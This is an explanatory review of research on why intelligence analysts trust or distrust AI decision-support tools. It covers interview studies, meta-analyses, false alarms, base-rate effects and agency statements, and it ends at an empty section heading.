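# What leads intelligence analysts to trust AI decision-support systems: performance, explainability and perceived utility

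## What do analysts use AI for, and what does it mean to trust it?

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into judgements that ministers, officials and military commanders can act on. An AI decision-support system, or AI tool for short, is software that informs these judgements but does not replace them. Agencies have used some of these tools for years, for instance to translate documents or find vehicles in satellite photographs. More recently they have added large language models, which read and write text. Analysts lose the help of a good tool if they distrust it, but if they trust a tool where it is wrong, they pass its mistakes on to people who make serious decisions. Few published studies of this trust involve serving analysts, and most of those are small, so much of the evidence comes from people other than analysts doing other tasks.

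### From a question to an assessment

Governments run intelligence services because their leaders cannot see everything for themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin calls intelligence a delegation of the decision-maker's senses and sense-making. This work is usually described as the intelligence cycle. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, gives a simplified British version with four functions: tasking, which sets the requirement for information; collection, by the agencies; analysis and assessment; and dissemination of the finished product. In practice all four can run at once. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes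 using AI to make that overlap routine.

A minister might want to know whether a neighbouring state will move missile launchers up to the border within the next month. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that maintains standards for UK analysts, sets out the skills for answering such a question in its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023). The analyst first works with the minister's staff to refine the question and agree a deadline. She plans what information she needs, gathers it, looks for gaps and asks collectors to fill them. She weighs her sources for bias and reliability, tests rival explanations, and reaches a judgement with a probability and a statement of how much confidence the evidence allows. Colleagues challenge the judgement, and she keeps a record of her sources that is good enough for someone else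 to retrace the argument.

This is all-source work, meaning she uses everything available, secret and public, including academic journals and press reports. A single-source analyst works on one stream of intelligence. An imagery analyst counts and identifies launchers in satellite photographs, while an analyst of intercepts works out who was speaking and what they said. The all-source analyst works from their reports and may never see the photograph or hear the recording. Hughes and colleagues point out that AI can be used during collection or during the later analysis. If it is used early, she has to decide how far to trust a colleague's report that relies on a tool she has never used, and her side of the process still has to explain any limits in the evidence to the minister.

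Questions also differ in whether anyone can check the answer. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, separates puzzles, which new information can solve, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no answer yet. Whether a neighbouring country had six launchers at a certain base on Tuesday is a puzzle, while whether its president will order them forward is a mystery. People can score a tool on puzzles, but they may have to wait years to score it on mysteries, or never be able to. An analyst then has little to base her trust on except how the tool's reasoning looks.

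### What the tools return

Analysts use AI because there is more data available than they can get through. Dstl estimates that it would take millions of analysts to process all of it. The AI tools that help with this produce several kinds of output, and each kind is prone to different errors.

A detection or alert picks an item out of a mass of material, such as a vehicle in a photograph or an odd pattern of calls. The analyst can check the item by looking at it, but she can't easily check everything the tool passed over, so false alarms are much easier to discover than misses. Hughes and colleagues worry that tools tuned to familiar patterns could keep analysts searching in one place when what they need is in another. A classification labels an item already in hand (this vehicle is a launcher, this voice belongs to a particular general), often with a score attached. The score looks like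 a probability, but it can't be relied on as one until someone has compared such scores with outcomes.

Analysts who do not read the original language need help to check an AI translation, and a summary alone does not show what was left out. Language models also answer questions and draft passages. Their false sentences can read as well as true ones, so analysts have to trace each claim to a source to tell which are true.

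An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching databases, opening documents, comparing them and writing up the result, and chooses each step as it goes. Errors can build up across the steps, a problem that Hughes and colleagues raise for any system in which one model works on another's output. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the steps are independent and nothing later catches a mistake, the whole chain comes out right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Real agents repair some of their own errors, so this calculation illustrates the risk but doesn't estimate how reliable any product is.

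### What the agencies have said

In an April 2026 speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The projects covered areas such as data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review. He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

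He also promised that the software would not do analysts' thinking for them. That is a little hard to reconcile with using it to draft key judgements, which contain most of the thinking. The AI-generated report raises a similar problem. The Decoder describes it as fully autonomous, a stronger claim than Defense One makes. A report that AI writes from start to finish is decision support only if an analyst still decides what to do with it.

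The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, was blunter about risk. He said in a June speech that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and would experiment and correct course as it went, though only people could decide which path to follow (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). Part of the pressure comes from the White House. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the agencies to buy AI faster (Collins, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026).

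The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, has used various forms of AI for many years, according to its deputy director, Tim Kosiba. ExecutiveGov quotes him as saying that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output to keep the agency within the law. In September, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's cybersecurity chief wants AI to help analysts sift large stores of data and expects it to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks. Days later, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan for five new mission centres, one of them for AI, in a reorganization due to begin in October.

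The director of GCHQ and the chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote in their foreword to Hughes and colleagues' 2024 study that AI was not new to GCHQ and that without it the assessment community risked "drowning in data", but they named no particular tools. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) lists summarisation, translation, sentiment analysis, profiling and the search for key information as likely uses, though the campaign group is inferring this from outside the agencies.

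Ratcliffe gave no error rate for any tool, and Defense One's account of Ellis's speech doesn't include one either. Outsiders can learn from such statements what the agencies hope AI will do, but not how often it is right.

### The standards an assessment must meet

Whatever a tool contributes, the finished assessment has to meet professional standards. In the United States these come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applies to all US intelligence agencies. The office first issued standards in 2007 and last revised them in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine tradecraft standards, which oblige the analyst to:

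- describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods
- express and explain uncertainty
- keep information apart from assumptions and judgements
- analyse alternatives
- show relevance to the customer and address implications
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how a judgement has changed or stayed the same
- make accurate judgements
- use visual material where it helps

Directive 203 also defines the terms analysts use for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. A confidence level describes the basis for a judgement, such as the evidence, and an analyst may not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. "The launchers will probably move" and "We have low confidence in this judgement" must therefore be separate sentences.

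The UK standards grew out of the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key judgements about Iraq's weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. PHIA (2025) lists eight standards, which require assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. To meet the auditable standard, analysts keep a fully referenced version of each product and record the methods they used. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, also from PHIA, describes two tools analysts use to express uncertainty: the Probability Yardstick, a standard set of words for likelihood, and Analytical Confidence Ratings, which convey the strengths and limits of a judgement. The Joint Intelligence Organisation counts over 1,700 analysts across government in the profession that PHIA heads.

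Neither set of standards mentions AI, but they give analysts reasons both for and against using it. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could breach the requirement to be comprehensive, because people alone will miss patterns in so much data. They also warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the tools save, making it harder to be timely. An analyst who uses a tool must still tell her readers how good her sources are and how sure she is, and it is an open question whether AI outputs give her enough information to do so.

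### Trust, reliance and the launchers

The most useful definition of trust here comes from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines it as the attitude that an agent, here an AI tool, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because an analyst who could see the right answer at a glance would not need to trust the tool, and she would risk nothing by trusting it if mistakes had no consequences.

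Reliance refers to whether an analyst accepts, checks or ignores a tool's output. Trust and reliance often go together, but an analyst with serious doubts about a tool may accept its output because her deadline is an hour away, and one who thinks highly of it may check everything because the rules require it. Behaviour is therefore an uncertain guide to trust, and some researchers have instead asked analysts to describe incidents in which they gained or lost it. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a tool deserves trust for a given task, regardless of how its users feel about it.

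Suppose the launcher detector is right about 95 per cent of the launchers it flags in open desert but only 60 per cent of those it flags in forest, which makes it much less trustworthy in forest. An analyst who trusts it in the desert and doubts it in the forest has calibrated trust, meaning that her trust matches the tool's actual reliability on the task at hand. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, such as a forest flag that is really a logging truck, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one, such as a desert flag that marks a real launcher. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The analyst shows it if an intercept places the missile unit hundreds of kilometres away and she sides with the flag because a machine produced it. Automation bias is only one of several causes of overreliance, since an analyst who doesn't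 favour machines might accept the same wrong flag because she is tired.

If she accepts all 200 flags, 24 false launchers go into her assessment, 8 from the desert and 16 from the forest. If she checks every flag at ten minutes each, and her checks catch every error, no false launchers get through, but the work takes 33 hours, most of her week. If she checks only the forest flags, she spends under seven hours and lets the 8 false desert flags through. By the strict definition, those 8 are still cases of overreliance. She may reasonably accept them if the minister wants a rough count, but not if the minister is choosing targets.

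This is why maximum trust is the wrong goal. If this analyst trusted the detector completely, she would stop checking the forest, and the false launchers in her assessment would triple even as her answers in a user survey improved. Too little trust would also waste time, here about 26 extra hours of checking. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the American policy institute SCSP and its Australian counterpart ASPI, reported that some managers of analysts had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. A ban prevents analysts from relying on wrong outputs, but it also stops them from using correct ones.

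Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Hughes and colleagues imagine one decision-maker who reads an AI-based warning of imminent attack and stays alarmed after human analysts have found a lower risk, and another who disregards a system because news reports described the failure of a different one. The tool's reliability may change too. They cite a 2022 study by Vela and colleagues of machine-learning models in general, not intelligence tools, in which performance degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases as new data drifted away from the training data. Agencies also change suppliers, so an analyst who has learned where one model fails may have to do the same for the next. Defense One reported Ellis as saying that the CIA wants to spread its AI work across several vendors.

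## What do analysts say made them gain or lose trust?

The most direct evidence comes from interviews by Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper, researchers at the American company Sonalysts, who asked people in US intelligence about times they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. *Trustable AI* (2021) reported early results from naval intelligence, and *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) reported the full study. Explainability, meaning how well a user can understand what a tool is doing and why, came out at or near the top in both. The other leading factor was usefulness in the 2021 paper but performance in the 2022 paper.

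### How the interviews worked

Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954. The interviewer asks for a specific event instead of general opinions, which may only repeat what everybody says, such as that AI ought to be transparent. To describe a particular failure, a person has to name the tool, the task and what happened next. Each participant chose an AI technology from their own intelligence work and a defining event, or series of events, that changed their trust in it.

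*Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) contains a later, shorter version of the interview script. Interviewers ask what training the person had, whether the tool does a job the person used to do, and how long ago the event took place. They also ask how critical the task is on a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 means that a failure would lead to deaths or the loss of the mission. The person's account of the event takes up most of the 30-to-45-minute interview.

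*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022), a follow-up paper on the same data, reports that the full collection holds 30 incidents from 29 people. The participants had worked in various intelligence disciplines across the US military and intelligence agencies. They included people who collected intelligence as well as analysts, and the researchers also recruited military decision-makers who used intelligence.

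To find out what the stories had in common, Dorton and Harper took a list of candidate factors from earlier research on trust, both in machines and between people. The 2021 report gives eleven:

- reputation: other people endorse the tool
- usability: it is easy to work with
- predictability: the user can foresee what it will do
- security: it protects operations and data
- utility: it is useful for the task
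- goal congruence: its goals match the user's
- reliability: it works consistently over time
- understandability, explainability and feedback, counted as one factor: the user can understand what it is doing, why and how
- trialability: the user can try it before adopting it
- job replacement: the user worries about losing a job to it
- errors and false alarms: its information is free of them, or not

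A research team then marked each factor as present or absent in each story. Dorton and Stanley note that in the 2022 study the coders worked independently, settled their disagreements and measured how closely they had agreed. The coding doesn't record how much a factor mattered, so a passing complaint about the interface counts as much as a mistake that made someone give up on a tool.

### Nine naval stories

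The 2021 report covers four stories about gaining trust and five about losing it, most of them from people in tactical intelligence or operations. It gives these counts:

| Factor | Gains (of 4) | Losses (of 5) | All (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Utility | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five losses of trust involved a tool that people did not properly understand. For instance, some search and rescue planners fed bad data into a geospatial product and could not find the errors in its output because they did not know the theory behind it. A ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice. In the stories about gaining trust, analysts said they could accept wrong outputs when they understood the algorithm well enough to know why it had gone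 wrong. One signals collector used a tool only for leads, knowing it was a poor classifier.

On utility, an all-source analyst described one tool as so essential that the mission would fail without it. Another analyst expected a tool to be useful, but then learned that it relied on bad assumptions and saw that it gave bad answers. Dorton and Harper discuss this second case under utility, though bad answers are surely a matter of performance too.

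No participant mentioned predictability. This may be because, as one participant said, submarine warfare means dealing with ambiguous information and the tools only make estimates. Participants mentioned errors only when explaining why they lost trust. Reputation came up only as a reason for gaining trust, and a colleague's endorsement could create some trust before a person had used the tool.

Poor explainability appeared in every loss of trust, including all three that involved errors, so nobody blamed an error alone. At least five of the nine stories involved both explainability and utility, since the two counts add up to fourteen. With this much overlap, nine stories are too few to separate the factors. They are also not a random sample. Even if they were, eight out of nine would be compatible with a true share of about 57 to 98 per cent, and six out of nine with about 35 to 88 per cent.

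### The watchstander's report

One participant's account shows how hard it is to identify a single cause. An aircraft carrier was off the coast of Virginia, qualifying for deployment, when a watch supervisor took a short break. The supervisor returned to find that a junior watchstander had reported a dangerous but unlikely aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the report could not be true, given the ship's position, its distance from the threat and other intelligence on the threat's location.

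The software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The watchstander did not know about this setting, and the software gave no reason for the label. No one was harmed, but the officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section. They needed almost half the deployment to win it back, and the watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls. Dorton and Harper warn that in contested waters, or under a less experienced officer, the mistake could have ended like the one in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

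They present this as a story about explainability, and a reason printed beside the label might well have stopped the report. But the story also fits other categories. To the officer, it was a false alarm. The designers could reply that the tool worked as they had set it, and that the problem was a setting unsuited to the waters off the coast of Virginia. A sentence in training about the default setting might have worked as well as an explanation of this one contact. MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), a list of questions for AI developers, reuses the story under awareness of biases and default settings, and has a separate entry for explainability. In addition, most of the trust lost in the story was trust in people.

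### The thirty incidents

In the full study, Dorton and Harper found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors and that most incidents involved two or more factors. They also looked for themes beyond the list of factors, and found that a participant's trust often depended on what colleagues and developers did with a tool and on whether users helped develop it.

MITRE quotes several of these incidents. One participant gained trust in a model because it showed the words and phrases that had made it flag something, and they were the right ones to look for. Users lost trust in another tool, which was designed to watch for a rare target. It ran all the time but produced nothing until it detected something, so they thought it was broken when it was working correctly.

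Trust could also grow when performance was not especially good. One participant became more confident in an algorithm because its results were consistently imperfect, which gave people a way to test whether it was working properly. Another gained trust in a threat classifier because it could learn from new intelligence as its targets changed.

Correct outputs were not always enough to keep users' trust. Users of one geospatial tool believed its results but lost trust in it when they realised they did not know what red meant on its red, yellow and green map. Red could have meant that they should never go to an area, or that they should be extra alert if they did. A researcher categorising this account could count it as a failure of explainability, utility or both.

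### Why performance and utility change places

The sample may explain part of the difference. The 2021 report describes its results as early findings, and Dorton later treats both publications as reports of one study. The thirty incidents therefore probably include the nine, which makes the 2022 result a poor independent check on the 2021 one. If participants' views did shift, the shift must come from the other 21 incidents, which cover a wider range of intelligence work. People in naval operations may be slower to blame a tool for being wrong, as the man who talked about submarine warfare seemed to be.

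Differences in coding alone could produce the same change. The 2021 list has no "performance" factor. It divides the idea among reliability, errors and false alarms, and arguably predictability, but combines understandability, explainability and feedback into one factor. Coders make a factor look less common by splitting it and more common by merging it with related ones. If they grouped the parts of performance under one heading for the 2022 study, performance would have risen in the ranking even if the participants had said nothing new. People also seldom tell stories about a tool being right, though they do say that it helped. Dorton and Harper noticed part of this problem in 2021, when they suggested that a lack of errors might appear in the stories as utility or reliability.

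The categories also overlap in practice. MITRE describes intelligence users who came to trust a tool with poor accuracy and precision, meaning that many of its alerts were false. They cared more about recall, the share of real threats it caught, because they had far more data than they could read and anything it found was a gain. Recall is a measure of performance, but it was also what made the tool useful to them. In another case, a team built predictive models that performed well when they had enough data, but real operations could never supply it and the programme was cancelled. MITRE lists this as a failure of utility, though users in the field could fairly have called it a failure of performance.

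Dorton raises a similar doubt about his own findings. In seven cases participants judged a tool by the people who labelled or supplied its data, and he concedes that bad data may just indicate a performance problem. It makes more sense to read the two reports as agreeing that people trust tools that work for them. Neither shows whether accuracy or usefulness matters more, because people's accounts of a tool that works usually describe both.

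### From incidents to questions for developers

Dorton moved to MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, where he and Jeff Stanley turned incidents like these into a resource for developers. They used 8 new interviews, 29 incidents from the earlier publications and 30 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI harmed people. Four of the new interviews were in defence and intelligence, three in aviation and one in healthcare. For each incident, they asked what had affected trust and what the developers could have done about it. They merged the resulting 101 items into 53 and sorted them into eight groups, from user requirements to maintenance after release.

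Each item pairs questions with a real example. In one interview, users protested when a new display left out the raw data, because they had relied on faint signals in it to see where the AI was missing something. In the resulting item, developers consider what raw data users might need to check outputs, and how to keep it available but out of the way. Dorton and Stanley suggest that developers and users discuss the questions together for 30 to 60 minutes in each development cycle. They admit that a team could dismiss awkward questions as not applicable or give superficial answers, and that ELATE does not include guidance on fixing the problems it uncovers.

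Explainability of outputs is only one of the 53 items. Others cover software updates, technical support, the quality of labelled data and the loss of manual skills. Dorton and Stanley say only that each item applies to at least one incident, not how often it occurs, so the number of other items doesn't make explainability less important. Much of their material has little to do with intelligence, such as Tesla cars that braked without warning and disturbing videos that YouTube showed to toddlers. They kept incidents from the database only if someone had lost trust. They take the drop from 101 items to 53 as a sign that they were running out of new ones, but this is fairly weak evidence because they decided which items were similar enough to merge.

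### What the stories leave out

Interviews about past events depend on memory. The watchstander event was already several years old when Dorton and Harper wrote it up, and people looking back on a failure tend to settle on a single, simple cause. They also choose which stories to tell, and months of correct output rarely make a good story. This may partly explain why errors appear only among the reasons for losing trust, and why nobody named the absence of errors as a reason for gaining it.

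A more serious problem is that the studies have no comparison group. Suppose that nine in ten of the tools these people used were hard to understand. Even if explainability had no effect on trust, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) that five stories picked at random all involved such a tool. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often people kept their trust in tools they did not understand. Participants' accounts suggest that explainability was a cause, but people can be wrong about why they changed their minds.

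The interviews also did not measure whether anyone's trust was justified. The users who thought their silent detection tool was broken were wrong. Another participant assumed, without evidence, that developers had fixed a tool's earlier failures. The coding treats justified and unjustified gains in trust the same way. A developer who used the results only to raise trust could therefore make overreliance worse.

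Dorton's paper was cleared for release in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, so none of its thirty incidents involves a chatbot of that generation. The systems in them mostly detect, classify, predict or recommend. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) argues that generative AI, unlike these systems, takes part in an analyst's reasoning and can shape how the analyst frames a problem. Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, presents no new data on analysts. If she is right, the critical incident technique can miss this influence. An analyst will remember an impossible threat on a radar screen, but may never notice that a fluent draft steered her away from a better hypothesis, and so would have no incident to report.

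### Newer evidence and other kinds of evidence

Later work with intelligence professionals gives some support to each of the leading factors. One intelligence user interviewed for ELATE had lost trust in a search tool because it mixed primary and secondary sources without distinguishing them. That complaint concerns both usefulness and sourcing, and it relates directly to the tradecraft standards. UK practitioners who spoke to Dstl raised questions about utility and performance. They wanted to know whether they needed AI, whether a given tool was any good and how they could measure that. SCSP and ASPI found that managers who restricted generative AI doubted that it added much to what expert analysts could already do.

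In an experiment reported in *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security each used one of two versions of a tool that summarised news reports to look for signs of a terrorist plot. One version was close to a black box. The other added background on the system, more ways to explore the topics and access to the original documents. Analysts who had the fuller version reported significantly higher trust on only one dimension, the tool's purpose. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects, and because the versions differed in several ways, it can't show which feature made the difference. Still, the result suggests that explanation has a narrower effect on trust than the incident stories imply.

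Research on language models in other professions suggests that people judge a model by its results first and its reasoning second. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) studied people who sort interviews and other text into themes. Most of them judged the model by how meaningful and good its results were, without examining its reasoning. Only those who knew the models' limitations valued detailed rationales, and even they preferred to go straight to the data. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a study in which researchers talked through their work with AI tools, 11 of 15 participants had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking outputs. Some output was accurate but so generic that they still did not know how far to trust it. The eleven factors from 2021 do not clearly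 cover shallow output, except perhaps under utility.

Intelligence analysts may care more about reasons than these researchers do, because they have to defend their judgements to others. *Efficiency with Rigor!* makes a similar distinction between the people who use the model, who seldom ask for a justification, and the readers of their work, who need one before they accept it. In Britain, Hughes and colleagues found that national security decision-makers wanted a high level of assurance about an AI system's performance and security before acting on intelligence that relied on it. These decision-makers also trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. An analyst who is satisfied with a tool's results may therefore still need an explanation to pass on.

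## How do a tool's accuracy and mistakes affect trust?

In experiments where researchers changed only a tool's accuracy, higher accuracy raised trust, though less than one might expect, and people reacted more to the mistakes they noticed than to the overall error rate. The interviews could not isolate the effect of performance, because tools that worked well were usually useful too.

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. A false alarm occurs when a tool flags something that isn't there, and a miss occurs when it overlooks something that is. A tool can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. It can also do well on familiar material and badly elsewhere. Dorton and Stanley cite a firearms detector that could not tell guns from school supplies once a school installed it. They also quote a drone pilot whose team always flew in the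 same field. He wanted to see the software work in a desert and at other times of year before he trusted it completely.

### How much weight accuracy carries

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) found that a robot's performance, including its reliability and false alarm rate, had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlations were 0.09 for characteristics of the person and 0.11 for those of the environment, neither clearly different from zero. These figures come from only ten papers, and the meta-analysis excluded studies of decision aids, which are what analysts use. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a later meta-analysis of 65 articles, covered AI more broadly and also found that reliability predicted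 trust, as did some factors unrelated to performance.

*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) includes the largest of these reviews, which pools 104 articles published up to April 2023, before research on chatbots like ChatGPT had really begun. Performance correlated with trust at 0.24, which, when squared, means that about 6 per cent of the variation in trust goes with performance. The correlation was 0.36 in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experiments. One likely reason is that people who like a tool rate it highly on both performance and trust when a survey asks about both. The correlation was also weaker when researchers measured what people did (0.14) than when they asked about attitudes (0.28).

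Perceived ability, meanwhile, correlated with trust at 0.70. Asking the same people about both probably inflated that figure, but the gap is large. It suggests that people trust tools they believe are capable, and that this belief depends only loosely on how well the tools work.

Yu's performance category includes ease of use and the expectation that the AI will help, so the correlation of 0.24 does not reflect accuracy alone. Yu estimates that in most settings the true correlation falls between −0.09 and 0.56. An experiment that compares an 80 per cent accurate tool with an 85 per cent accurate one will find a smaller effect than one that compares 60 per cent with 95.

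People can believe a tool's accuracy is changing when it is not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 online workers three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated tool had marked human faces. The tool was right 80 per cent of the time in every round, but the participants thought it was getting worse. In two further experiments, a simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the words behind each choice. Its accuracy also stayed at 80 per cent, but participants thought it was getting better.

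Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, because people can reasonably disagree about which words in a passage are most telling but not about whether a face is in the box. This can't be the whole explanation, since whether the passage came from a history book is not a matter of opinion. They also write in their abstract that correcting the image tool's mistakes lowered trust, but the trust ratings in that experiment did not differ significantly, so the change in perceived accuracy is the firmer result.

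### Which mistakes cost the most

Designers can lower the threshold at which a detector raises an alert so that it misses fewer launchers, but it then produces more false alarms. They usually prefer the lower threshold, according to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, but this leads to what researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. People who get many false alarms start to ignore alarms, including the true ones.

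False alarms have often damaged trust and performance more than misses have. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, doubts that false alarms are inherently worse, because most of the studies used difficult tasks in which people may not have known that the tool had missed anything. In a 2006 study that Müller cites, Madhavan and colleagues found that misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust when both were easy to see. If visibility explains the difference, an analyst's trust will depend mostly on false alarms, because those are the mistakes she sees.

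People also judge what a tool should detect by what they can see themselves. Müller notes that they underestimate the reliability of a detector that fails on images they find easy. This can mislead them because different things are hard for software and for people. A detector that misses a launcher in an open field seems unreliable, even if it finds launchers under netting better than any analyst does.

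In Müller's experiments, a simulated AI highlighted people near railway tracks and participants rated its performance. They had learned from an instruction video that the AI only detected people and could not assess danger, but their ratings still depended more on where people stood relative to the tracks than on anything else Müller varied. An analyst might likewise judge a detector more harshly for missing the launcher nearest the border, though the software contains no information about borders. She would be right that this miss could have worse consequences, but she can't infer from its location how often the detector fails.

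A tool's mistakes can hurt people's performance without reducing their trust in it. Huegli and colleagues tested professional airport screeners (99 in the final sample) on X-ray images of cabin bags, in which a simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives. Screeners missed more knives when the detector framed something harmless elsewhere in the bag. Müller cites the study as a case in which a detector's mistakes lowered performance but not trust. An imagery analyst could similarly miss a launcher at the edge of a photograph while studying a truck that the tool had flagged.

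### The rare-target problem

The way developers report accuracy can create distrust even when the tool works exactly as they promised. Suppose the launcher detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so that it flags 95 of every 100 images that contain a launcher. Its specificity is also 95 per cent, so it correctly ignores 95 of every 100 images that don't. It scans 10,000 images, and 10 of them contain a launcher. On average, this is the result:

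| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 509 alerts, or 1.9 per cent, are real. The developers can truthfully call the detector 95 per cent accurate because it is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 images, but the analyst who works through the alerts finds that about 98 in 100 are false. There is nearly a 40 per cent chance that her first 50 alerts will all be false, and if they are, she may well decide that the developers were lying.

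Because launchers are rare, even a small error rate on the empty images produces far more false alerts than real finds. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a detector that found all ten launchers would still be right in only 2 per cent of its alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, specificity would have to reach about 99.9 per cent. The detector that was right in 95 per cent of its desert alerts was much better than this one, because that figure covered only its alerts, not all the images it had scanned.

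A medical example shows the same gap. *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model* describes software that looks for a spinal condition in chest X-rays. Its developers tested it on equal numbers of people with and without the condition. They calculate that if 1 per cent of people had it, 10,000 X-rays would produce about 89 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so 31 per cent of alerts would be right. In an evenly split sample with the same error rates, 98 per cent would be right. Testing a tool on a sample with a high share of targets can therefore make it look far more reliable than its users will find it.

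The analyst is right to doubt any single alert, but she should keep using the detector because it has narrowed 10,000 images to 509 and kept nearly all the launchers. At a minute an image, reviewing those takes eight and a half hours instead of 167. An image without an alert has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing a launcher. The intelligence users who valued a tool for its recall, despite its many false alerts, had evidently seen these benefits for themselves.

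However, the analyst's own checking may suffer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening, readers tended to find cancers when half the cases had the disease but miss the same cancers when only 1 per cent did. The analyst's task is similar, since about 2 per cent of the alerts show launchers. After dismissing 300 alerts that show trucks, she may also dismiss one that shows a launcher.

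### When the answer comes late or never

Analysts often have no way to check a tool's output, whereas a radiologist can order another scan and an airport screener can open the bag. For mysteries such as the president's intentions, analysts may never be able to check. Even when they know something was missed, it can be hard to tell whether the tool was at fault. One user told Dorton that he could not tell whether the AI had failed to detect something or had flagged it and a colleague had dismissed it.

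A short track record is weak evidence of a tool's accuracy. If a tool has given ten correct outputs in a row, its error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a tool with that error rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a question comes up only twice a year, collecting ten outputs takes five years.

Intelligence users have found some other ways to check a tool. One asked another intelligence cell, which confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. Others routinely changed the value of one input to check that a tool was working properly. The other cell's confirmation is weaker than it seems if it and the AI relied on the same sensor, and changing one input can reveal only some of the possible faults. Expertise also helps users spot errors, but it can fade. Dorton and Stanley report that senior users lost trust in a tool because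 their junior colleagues no longer learned to do the analysis by hand and could not spot the tool's errors.

Adversaries make past accuracy an even weaker guide, because a test measures performance on the test images and a hostile army may present different ones. Suppose the neighbouring state finds a type of netting that hides its launchers from the detector. The detector now misses all ten, but its accuracy over the 10,000 images falls only from 95 per cent to 94.9. Decoys would instead produce false alarms until analysts stopped looking.

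There is little published evidence on how deception affects analysts' trust. Military users told Dorton and Stanley that they would lose trust in an AI if adversaries could interfere with the sensor data it relied on. They were predicting their own behaviour, and if an adversary successfully deceived them, they would not know they had a reason to trust the AI less.

### Losing trust and getting it back

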